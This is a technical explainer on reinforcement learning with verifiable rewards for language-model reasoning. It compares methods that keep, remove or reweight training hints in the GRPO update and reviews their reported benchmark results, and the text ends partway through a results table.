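# Hints in reinforcement learning for reasoning: keeping or removing the hint when the policy is updated

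## Hints in reasoning training and where they enter the update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, a checking program (the verifier) compares each final answer with the known one, and an update to the model's weights makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Much of the work is on mathematics, where answers are easy to compare. The method is weak on problems the model never gets right, because the verifier gives every response a zero and the update has no correct response to reinforce.

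Several research groups put a hint in the model's context during training, either a piece of advice or the opening part of a solution, so that the model solves some problems it would otherwise always fail. After training, the model has to solve problems without hints. The training responses are generated from a prompt that includes the hint, but the update can compute their probabilities either with the hint in context or without it. If it leaves the hint out, it can also reweight the responses to make up for the change of context. Published methods have used all three approaches, which can differ by only a line or two of code but maximise different objectives.

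### The policy and its gradient

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), conditional on the text before it. That conditional distribution is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the probabilities multiply:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

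The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to problem $x$. Adding a hint $h$ to the context changes the distribution to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)$, though the weights stay the same. A response that is likely under this new distribution may be very unlikely given the problem alone, and people use the model without hints once training is over.

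The verifier's reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward on a problem is simply the model's probability of success, $p$. To raise it, training needs the derivative of an average over responses whose distribution itself depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this derivative is again an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

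This is the policy gradient. A trainer can estimate it by sampling responses (rollouts), scoring them, and pushing up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. In practice, trainers replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline, such as the average reward of the other rollouts. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimator token by token, as the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t$. For a language model, the action $a_t$ is the next token and the state $s_t$ is the context plus the tokens the model has already written.

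The derivation requires responses to be sampled from the same distribution whose log-probabilities appear in the gradient, with the same context. Ordinary training meets this condition automatically. Sampling with a hint and computing the gradient without it breaks the condition, unless a correction accounts for the mismatch.

### Ratios, clipping and GRPO

The standard correction is older than hints and had another purpose. Sampling is expensive, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step the policy has moved and the rollouts are slightly stale. PPO, the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, therefore multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, the token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

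$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A token that had probability 0.2 when the model wrote it and has 0.3 now gets a weight of 1.5. More generally, if we sample responses from a distribution $b$ and weight each $f(y)$ by $\pi(y)/b(y)$, the average has the same expectation as if we had sampled from $\pi$ directly, provided that $b(y)$ is nonzero wherever $\pi(y)$ and $f(y)$ are both nonzero. This equality requires the ratio for the whole response, called the sequence ratio, which is the product of its token ratios. PPO instead uses each token ratio separately.

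Before the first step, every ratio equals 1 and the objective has the same gradient as the plain policy gradient. Later steps can move the ratios far from 1, so PPO clips the ratio to the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, typically with $\epsilon=0.2$, and takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond the range when its advantage is positive, or to lower it beyond the range when its advantage is negative. The ratio can still leave the interval, because the clip only flattens the objective in those cases. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The unclipped objective averaged −0.39 and the clipped one 0.82, so clipping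 helped substantially, at least in that setting.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the ratio and the clip and changes where the advantage comes from. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and for language models that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it. For each problem the old policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts and compares their rewards. With $\bar r$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviation, rollout $i$ has the advantage

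$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ carries the same $\hat A_i$. With $T_i$ for the length of that rollout, the objective is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

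The last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model before this training. Work on hints often switches it off by setting $\beta=0$. Because a rollout's score is measured only against the other rollouts for the same problem, practitioners tend to sample many per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and took only one update after each round of sampling, which makes the ratio 1 whenever the code uses it. In ordinary GRPO, then, the ratio is a modest correction for stale samples, but with hints it can have a much larger effect.

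### Why hard problems teach nothing

In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, which is called an all-fail group, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no policy gradient. The advantages are also zero when all eight are right, but this does little harm.

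If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group is all right with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is therefore

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For $G=8$, the expression is about 8% at $p=0.01$ and about 94% at $p=0.3$, and it peaks above 99% at $p=0.5$. When $p$ is small, it is close to $Gp$, so at $p=0.001$ about one in 125 groups of eight is usable.

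Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a defect of finite sampling: the expected reward need not be flat in $\theta$ just because eight sampled responses receive the same reward. That is right, but the exact gradient is also small when the success rate $p$ is low. By the policy-gradient formula, it equals $p$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over correct responses to the problem, so it shrinks along with $p$. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives a rare success a large weight when one is sampled.

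How much training data is wasted depends heavily on the model. Liao and colleagues counted the problems for which GRPO without hints never sampled a correct response during an entire training run. These made up 40.2% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. All three models trained on the same problems, so difficulty depends on both the model and the problem.

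Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,586 competition problems from the upper difficulty levels of the MATH dataset and found 595 that it failed in all 64 attempts. In the paper's evaluation before training, the model still solved these problems in 0.7% of single attempts. Its pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct) was 4.7%, so a training group of 16 would contain a success on roughly one of these problems in 21.

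Sampling more rollouts per problem helps somewhat. At $p=0.01$, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%, but requires eight times as much sampling. Trainers can also replace the uninformative groups with groups from other problems, which saves computation but, as Liao and colleagues object, tilts training toward problems the model can already solve. A hint raises $p$ itself. On a set of hard MATH problems, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.091 without help, which rose to 0.790 as they revealed more of the reference solution. However, a hint that pushes $p$ close to 1 produces groups whose answers are all correct, and the advantages vanish again.

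### Kinds of hint

*KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by the content and amount of the hint. Some methods give a fixed proportion of the solution as a prefix, some adapt the prefix's length to the problem or to the state of training, and some give abstract advice. Where the hint is placed also matters for the update. To illustrate the possible placements, suppose the problem is to find the sum of the squares of the roots of $x^2-5x+6=0$. The answer is 13.

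- **Conceptual advice in the prompt.** The problem comes with a line such as "try factoring the left-hand side". The model still has to find the factors and do everything after that.
- **A solution prefix in the prompt.** The problem comes with the first part of a correct solution, say "$x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$", together with an instruction to finish the job. The model then writes its own response from the beginning.
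- **A solution prefix forced at the start of the response.** The prompt contains only the problem, but the training code writes "$x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$" as the opening of the answer, and the model picks up from there: "so the roots are 2 and 3", and so on to 13.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the advice, which names a strategy the model could have found by itself, with the worked factorisation, which performs the critical step for it.

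Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, had GPT-4o write tutor-like advice that gives a direction without revealing the solution path, and they supplied it only after every unhinted rollout had failed. Agrawal and colleagues mostly put prefixes of the reference solution in the prompt, in steps of a fifth of the solution. They told the model to write its own solution without copying when the prefix was partial, and to paraphrase when they revealed the whole solution. PrefixRL, from Setlur and colleagues, forces the response to begin with the prefix.

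The model does not choose the tokens in a forced prefix, so the training code usually masks them, meaning that it leaves them out of the loss. As Agrawal and colleagues stress, the hint still affects the update, because the probabilities of the remaining tokens are conditional on the prefix. To remove the hint, the code has to recompute the probability of the model's own tokens without the prefix in the context. This is awkward because the continuation starts in mid-argument. "So the roots are 2 and 3" is a strange way to open a reply to the bare problem, and its probability there will be low for reasons that have little to do with whether the model can solve quadratics.

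### Two objectives and three updates

Once hints are in play there are two quantities that training could try to increase:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],\qquad J_h(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

$J$ is the expected reward given the problem alone, and $J_h$ is the expected reward given the problem and the hint. Both use the same verifier, correct answers and weights, but only $J$ matches how people will use the model. $J_h$ can rise without any gain in $J$. For example, when the hints are full solutions, a policy that copies the solution from its prompt scores highly on $J_h$ but gains nothing on $J$. The two can also rise together, because the same weights produce both distributions and a step that changes the hinted distribution will generally change the unhinted one too.

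For a hinted rollout, which the model sampled with $h$ in its context, the training code keeps or removes the hint when it computes the importance ratio. Each token's ratio has a numerator and a denominator, and the code can include the hint in the context of either, both or neither. The table gives the three combinations that matter here. Its last column gives the gradient that one token contributes at the first step after sampling, before any clipping.

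| Context in the numerator | Context in the denominator | Name | Gradient from one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| problem and hint | problem and hint | hint-present update | $\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})$ |
| problem alone | problem and hint | reweighted hint-removed update | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ |
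| problem alone | problem alone | unreweighted hint-removed update | $\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ |

The hint-present update makes successful responses more likely given both the problem and its hint, as in SAGE, from Liao and colleagues. The reweighted hint-removed update makes them more likely given the problem alone, and weights each token by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. Guide, from Nath and colleagues, and OC-GRPO, from Agrawal and colleagues, both take this form. The unreweighted hint-removed update also uses the probabilities given the problem alone, but treats the responses as though the model had produced them without the hint. The 2022 method STaR does much the same when it fine-tunes a model on explanations that the model wrote with the correct answer in view.

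Suppose a token in a successful rollout had probability 0.9 with the hint and would have had 0.3 without it, and the advantage is 1. The hint-present update raises the token's probability with the hint, using a weight of 1. The other two updates raise its probability without the hint. The reweighted update uses a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the unreweighted update uses a weight of 1.

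## Keeping the hint in the update

Keeping the hint in the update is the easiest of the three options to implement. The training code treats the problem and its hint as one prompt and runs GRPO on it as usual. SAGE (Liao et al.) works this way, using hints from the model being trained rather than from a stronger one.

### One training step

Each training problem comes with a reference solution, a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 that reached the right answer. SAGE prompts the current policy to act as a tutor, shows it the problem and the solution, and asks for hints at three levels. Level 1 points to the key idea, level 2 gives more of the method, and level 3 gives substantial guidance but leaves the student to finish. Level 0 means no hint. The instructions forbid revealing the final answer at any level.

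Liao and colleagues illustrate the levels with a competition problem that asks for the sum of all integer bases $b>9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The level-1 hint suggests rewriting the two numerals as expressions in $b$. The level-2 hint adds that if $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, it also divides any combination of the two in which $b$ cancels. The level-3 hint gives the subtraction, $(9b+7)-9(b+7)$, and says to list the divisors of the constant that remains. The model still has to find that the constant is $-56$, that $b+7$ must be 28 or 56, and that the bases 21 and 49 add up to 70.

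Suppose the model needs the level-2 hint. The step then runs as follows.

1. The policy writes eight responses to the bare problem. All are wrong, so this is an all-fail group and would contribute no gradient.
2. The policy writes a level-1 hint. The code appends it to the problem, and the policy writes eight new responses, which are also all wrong.
3. The policy writes a level-2 hint and eight more responses, and two of them are right. SAGE stops at the first level that produces a correct response, or at level 3 if none does.
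4. The verifier's rule is the same as ever, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
5. The code computes the log-probability of every token with the problem and the level-2 hint in context, and the update moves it up or down according to the advantage.

Of the 24 responses, only the last eight affect the weights. With each response's token log-probabilities added together, the loss that Liao and colleagues use is

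$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{mean}_i\,\hat A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,h)\big],$$

plus a penalty for drift from the reference model, which they switch off in their runs. They also clip, and the ratio for a hinted token has the hint in both halves, the numerator and the denominator.

All eight responses in a group share one hint because, for a given average success rate, hints of uneven strength produce fewer mixed groups. In the extreme case, one hint never works and another always works. Their success rates average 0.5, but neither hint ever produces a mixed group, whereas a single hint with a success rate of 0.5 produces a mixed group more than 99% of the time.

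SAGE-LIGHT, a variant that uses less compute, avoids the discarded groups. It raises a problem's hint level by one if the model solved it less than 35% of the time in the previous pass through the data, then samples only at the resulting level.

*Teach to Learn* (2026), a hint-annealing paper, gives a general form that adds two GRPO losses, one for responses to bare problems and one for hinted responses to problems that the model failed. When every response in a group fails, the group contributes nothing to the first loss, so the model learns from its hardest problems only through the second. Xia and colleagues, who train a separate model to write the hints, also keep the hint in both the sampling and the loss, and describe this as a design principle that hint-based methods share.

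### Results on problems without hints

Liao and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 15,000 problems, then tested them without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE-LIGHT | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
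| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 |

SAGE's gain over GRPO was largest for Llama, the model that left the most problems unsolved throughout GRPO training. SAGE reduced the share of problems that Llama never answered correctly during training from 40.2% to 30.0%, but reduced Qwen3's share only from 1.3% to 1.0%. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, SAGE also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points more than GRPO did.

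These comparisons fix the number of training steps rather than the amount of computation. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO. SAGE-LIGHT took 1.2 times as long and beat GRPO by 0.8 points, and that gain is probably a fairer measure of what the hints add. The reported scores also come from each method's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, so they are all somewhat inflated.

A second experiment used only about 4,500 very hard problems, for which the earlier run had never sampled a correct response. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 53.3% (with a shorter limit on response length than in the main runs) and reached 54.1% after training without hints. With hints at a fixed level, it reached 54.9% to 57.1% after 200 steps, depending on the level and who wrote the hints.

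After 400 training steps with level-2 hints, those written by the current policy gave 58.3%, compared with 56.5% for hints from GPT-5 and 55.4% for hints the model wrote once before training. Rotating through ten of these frozen hints per problem closed only 0.9 points of the gap between frozen and fresh hints, so variety explains only part of the benefit. At 200 steps, however, GPT-5's level-2 hints were marginally ahead. Full SAGE, which picks the hint level for each problem, reached 59.2%.

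Updates that use only hinted probabilities can therefore improve the hint-free policy, at least on these models. The loss above doesn't explain why, because $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ appears in it only for problems the model solved at level 0.

### The argument for using the same context

Liao and colleagues argue that the hint has to stay in the log-probability because it was in the prompt when the model wrote the response. If the code samples with the hint but differentiates $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, they write, "the update no longer corresponds to the gradient of any on-policy objective". An update is on-policy when its samples come from the same distribution it is adjusting, as the policy gradient requires. They expect the mismatch to be especially unstable when correct responses are rare. In their ablation, dropping the hint from the log-probability lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%.

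Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, base their argument for keeping the hint on the ratio. Their method withholds hints for the first 15% of training, so that the model can first solve what it can learn alone. After that, if every response in a group fails, the model is given a series of hints that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in advance, starting with the relevant concept and moving on to a plan and then to concrete calculations. As soon as a hinted response succeeds, it replaces one of the failures in the group. The hint appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that response's ratio, which Zhang and colleagues call "a standard on-policy ratio computed on a modified input". They report that putting the hint in the denominator alone destabilised training.

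On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 50.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for plain GRPO. When Liao and colleagues reran it on their own training problems, it scored slightly below GRPO on all three models, so the benefit seems to depend a lot on the setting.

Immediately after sampling, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and every ratio is exactly 1, however strong the hint is. SAGE draws responses for 128 problems and updates on 64 at a time, so the weights have already changed by the time it uses the second half of the batch, and those ratios differ slightly from 1. The clipping range runs from 0.8 to 1.28. If a token in a correct response had probability 0.5 with the hint, the objective stops rewarding further increases once that probability reaches 0.64, as clipping is meant to ensure. If the numerator and denominator of the ratio have different contexts, the ratio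 can start outside the range before any learning has happened, like the ratio of one third in the earlier example.

I would not dispute either argument as far as it goes, but both are narrower than they sound.

The objection from Liao and colleagues applies to dropping the hint without a correction. Reweighting by the sequence ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$, the hint-free objective, so the remaining objections to that update are noise and instability, which Zhang and colleagues raise. An update is also on-policy only relative to a context, so the gradient computed with the hint is correct for $J_h$ but not for $J$. Clipping likewise limits changes to the hinted distribution but doesn't directly limit changes to the hint-free one.

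### Why masking does not remove the hint

When the hint is a solution prefix at the start of the response, researchers usually mask its tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in PrefixRL, which takes prefixes from correct solutions found in earlier sampling, often after very many attempts. The current policy would be very unlikely to write some of these tokens, and training on them directly tends to make the updates unstable.

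If the prefix is the first $k$ tokens, a masked rollout contributes

$$\hat A\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\;y_1,\dots,y_k,\;y_{k+1},\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The mask removes the first $k$ terms of the sum, but every remaining term is still conditioned on the prefix $y_1,\dots,y_k$. Masking changes which tokens receive gradient without changing the context the code uses to compute their probabilities.

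In the earlier problem about the roots of $x^2-5x+6=0$, with the factorisation as the prefix, the masked update makes "so the roots are 2 and 3" more likely after $(x-2)(x-3)$. The model practises reading roots off a factorised quadratic, but the update does not directly encourage it to factorise one.

A forced prefix does have one advantage over a hint in the prompt. The model could in principle write the same opening unaided, so the probability of the whole response splits into two factors that both belong to the hint-free policy:

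$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_k\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_{k+1},\dots,y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_k).$$

The masked update improves the second factor, the chance of success once the prefix is written. This raises success without the hint in proportion to the first factor, the chance that the model writes the prefix by itself. On a hard problem, that chance is usually negligible. If the model would write the prefix once in a million attempts, raising its success rate after the prefix from 0.2 to 0.8 adds less than one in a million to its success rate without the hint.

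Training on the prefix tokens would address the first factor. *ADHint* (2025) does this with prefixes from a teacher model's solutions. It sets the denominator of each prefix token's ratio to 1, so the ratio equals the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.001 therefore gets a weight of 0.001, before a further adjustment to the gradient. The prefix tokens open the response, so each one is conditioned only on the problem and the prefix tokens before it. The update therefore trains the hint-free policy directly, but by imitating the teacher.

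### A policy with nothing shared

Consider a policy that is just a table, with separate entries for the problem alone, $(x)$, and for the problem with its hint in the prompt, $(x,h)$. There are two possible responses, one right and one wrong. Let $s_x$ be the log-odds of the right response given $x$, and $s_{xh}$ the log-odds given $x$ and $h$:

$$\pi(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_x}},\qquad \pi(\text{right}\mid x,h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{xh}}}.$$

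Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, so $s_x\approx-4.60$ and $s_{xh}=0$. Of eight hinted rollouts, four are right, with an advantage of +1 each, and four are wrong, with an advantage of −1 each. The derivative with respect to $s_{xh}$ is 0.5 for $\log\pi(\text{right}\mid x,h)$ and −0.5 for $\log\pi(\text{wrong}\mid x,h)$, so every rollout contributes +0.5 and the average gradient is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, $s_{xh}$ rises to 0.5 and hinted success rises to 62%.

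The derivative with respect to $s_x$ is zero for every rollout, because $s_x$ does not appear in $\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)$. Training can raise hinted success to 99%, but hint-free success will still be 1%. A better hint or a larger group would not change this.

Any transfer from a prompt hint must therefore come from parameters that the two contexts share. Setlur and colleagues make the same point about back-generalization, their term for improvement on the bare problem after training on the hinted one, and note that it is impossible in a tabular setting. We can model this sharing by adding a parameter $c$ for some skill useful in both contexts, so that $s_x=a_x+c$ and $s_{xh}=a_{xh}+c$. The hint-present gradient is the same for $a_{xh}$ and $c$, so half of any increase in $s_{xh}$ comes from $c$. When hinted success reaches 99%, $c$ has risen by about 2.3, which raises hint-free success from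 1% to about 9% with no updates on the bare problem.

For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the general rule is

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta J\cdot\nabla_\theta J_h.$$

In the table, the two gradients involve different parameters, so their product is zero. In a language model, both contexts use the same weights, so the product is generally not zero and can be positive or negative.

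Scaf-GRPO is a partial exception to the zero-transfer result because it puts one hinted success in a group with unhinted failures. In a group of eight, the seven failures each have an advantage of about −0.38, and the code computes their probabilities from the problem without the hint. Lowering those probabilities shifts some hint-free probability toward correct responses, even in a tabular policy. The shift averages about a third of $\nabla p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate and $\nabla p$ is its exact gradient, which is tiny when $p$ is small. Liao and colleagues also object to such groups because an advantage is hard to interpret when its baseline mixes two contexts.

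### When the two objectives disagree

Sharing parameters can also do harm. In an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the policy has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ of choosing a shortcut over a robust method. The shortcut always succeeds with the hint and never without it, as might happen if the model copied a key result from its prompt. The robust method succeeds with probability $\beta$ in either case, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The two objectives are

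$$J(\theta)=(1-\theta)\beta,\qquad J_h(\theta)=\theta+(1-\theta)\beta.$$

The slope of $J$ is $-\beta$ and the slope of $J_h$ is $1-\beta$, so any change in $\theta$ that raises one lowers the other. With $\beta=0.4$ and $\theta=0.2$, the policy succeeds 52% of the time with the hint and 32% without it. The hint-present update raises $\theta$ until the policy always succeeds with the hint and never succeeds without it. Success without the hint is highest at $\theta=0$, where it is 40%.

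This shows that updating with the hint present can ruin the hint-free policy, but it gives little evidence of how often that will happen. The toy policy has to choose the shortcut equally often with and without a hint. A language model can condition its behavior on whether the prompt contains a hint, so it might learn to copy only when one is present. Results without the hint would then be closer to those in the table above, with little harm and little transfer.

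Some methods train on both bare and hinted problems, and *POPE* (2026) uses equal numbers of each. In the toy problem, the sum of the two objectives has slope $1-2\beta$. Mixing therefore favours the robust method only if that method already succeeds more than half the time, which it does not on hard problems.

Weaker hints could also resolve the conflict. If the shortcut succeeds with probability $s$ when the hint is present, rather than always, the slope of $J_h$ becomes $s-\beta$, and the conflict disappears once $s$ falls below $\beta$. SAGE keeps its hints weak by withholding the final answer and using the weakest hint that produces a success. But $\beta$ is small on the problems that need hints, so a shortcut that works only occasionally can still be the better choice under $J_h$.

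## Why training with a hint can help without it

Updating the model with the hint present changes the same weights it uses without the hint, so how much the update helps hint-free performance depends on how similarly the network processes the problem in the two cases. POPE and PrefixRL both keep the hint in the update and improve hint-free results. The two papers, which share an author, also give the most developed explanations of why this happens.

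### How an update crosses between contexts

At its last layer, a language model multiplies an internal vector $z$, which encodes everything in its context, by a weight matrix $W$. This gives a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to $W$ is

$$\nabla_W\log\pi(y)=(e_y-\pi)\,z^\top,$$

where $e_y$ is 1 at token $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the vector of all the token probabilities. Suppose a successful hinted rollout contains $y$ at a point where the internal vector is $z_h$ and the probabilities are $\pi_h$. Suppose the same token would also be a good choice at some point in a hint-free response, where the vector is $z$. One small step on the hinted token, with learning rate $\eta$, changes its hint-free log-probability by about

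$$\eta\hat A\,\big[(e_y-\pi)\cdot(e_y-\pi_h)\big]\,\big[z\cdot z_h\big].$$

The first bracket is never negative, so the sign and much of the size of the transfer depend on $z\cdot z_h$, the similarity of the two internal vectors. In the tabular policy of the previous section, each context has its own entry, so this product is zero. In a real network, the lower layers add terms that also depend on similarity between the two computations.

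On a hard problem, a large relative improvement can be hard to notice at first. The gradient of the hint-free success rate $p$ is $p\,g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of a correct response's log-probability. A small step of size $\eta$ on the hinted objective $J_h$ therefore changes $\log p$ by about $\eta\,g\cdot\nabla J_h$, which has no factor of $p$. If hinted training multiplies $p$ by 20, from 0.0005 to 0.01, the model still fails 99% of the time. But the share of groups of eight that contain a success rises from 0.4% to 8%, which gives ordinary GRPO on the bare problem more successes to reinforce.

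### POPE and its account of transfer

*POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), by Qu, Setlur and colleagues, combines the two kinds of training. The privileged information is a human-written solution that the model won't have when it is deployed. The hard problems were ones that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. For each problem, Qu and colleagues tried prefixes of the solution at evenly spaced lengths and kept the shortest one that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.

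The prompt includes the prefix and an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already contains and continue from there. The hinted and unhinted versions of each problem appear equally often, and GRPO treats them as separate problems.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer using good states, which are points in a solution from which the model can reach the answer fairly reliably. Let $q$ be the chance that a hint-free rollout reaches a good state, and $v$ the chance that it succeeds from there. If $q=0.01$ and $v=0.02$ before training, a hint-free rollout succeeds this way once in 5,000 attempts. Hinted rollouts start in a good state, so training on them can raise $v$, say to 0.6. With $q$ unchanged, the hint-free success rate is then 0.006. In groups of eight rollouts, about one group in 21 now contains a success, compared with one in 625 before. These successes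 reinforce the opening steps that led to the good state, so $q$ starts to rise as well.

The weak point is $q$, which would be negligible if the only good state were the exact text of the prefix. Qu and colleagues argue that the relevant state is instead the model's internal representation, and that many different texts can lead to similar representations. Models trained for long reasoning also check their work, return to earlier steps and start again. When a hinted rollout does this, it passes through states that a hint-free rollout could plausibly reach, and it earns reward there. On this account, transfer depends on the model following instructions well enough to use a hint it could not have written, and on backtracking, which brings hinted rollouts closer to the start of the problem.

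*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier anonymous version of the paper, gives a more literal explanation. Reasoning models tend to begin by restating the problem, along with the hint if there is one. In the quadratic example, a hinted response might open with "the partial solution factors this as $(x-2)(x-3)$, so the roots are 2 and 3". The hint in the prompt receives no gradient, but this sentence does because the model wrote it. The update therefore makes the factorisation more likely, at least with the hint in context. A masked prefix at the start of the response isn't reinforced in this way.

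The same version shows a trained model working on the equation $\tfrac15\log_2 x=\sin(5\pi x)$. The hint narrows the search to $x$ between $1/32$ and 32, and the model derives the same interval without the hint. But the version includes no hint-free rollout from before training for comparison, and bounding $x$ is a natural first step here, so the example is only suggestive.

### Testing the overlap account

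The most direct test in *POPE* changes the instruction so that the model is asked to use the partial solution silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to any of it, and to begin at the next new step. If backtracking into the hint creates the overlap, this change should weaken transfer. Compared with models trained with the original instruction, models trained with the modified one solved more of the hinted problems, improving $J_h$, but had a lower pass@32 on the bare versions, worsening $J$.

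Qu and colleagues also compared solutions written without the hint to one inequality problem, which asks for the smallest constant that bounds a sum. After training with the original instruction, the model treated the constant as the maximum of the sum and tried extreme sequences, as in the hint, but it did not reproduce the hint's geometric sequence. After training with the modified instruction, its solution had little in common with the hint.

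This is good evidence that the content of hinted responses affects transfer. It is weaker evidence about internal states, because the modified instruction removes both the revisiting of earlier steps and the restated hint text that would otherwise receive gradient, and either change could explain the drop.

In another experiment, Qu and colleagues tested whether any easier problem would help as much as a hinted one. They trained a model on one hard problem alongside a companion problem: the same problem with its hint, an easy problem on a similar topic, or an easy problem on an unrelated topic. They matched the companions for initial success rate. Only the hinted version clearly sped up learning on the hard problem, and the unrelated problem slowed it substantially. They attribute the slowdown to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already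 earn reward at the expense of those that don't. Since all three companions earned reward from the start, the hinted version's advantage presumably comes from what it shares with the hard problem.

The table below shows the results from full training sets. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and every score is for problems without hints. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

| Training problems | Method | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
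|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| 256 hard | GRPO | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| 256 hard | POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | GRPO | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
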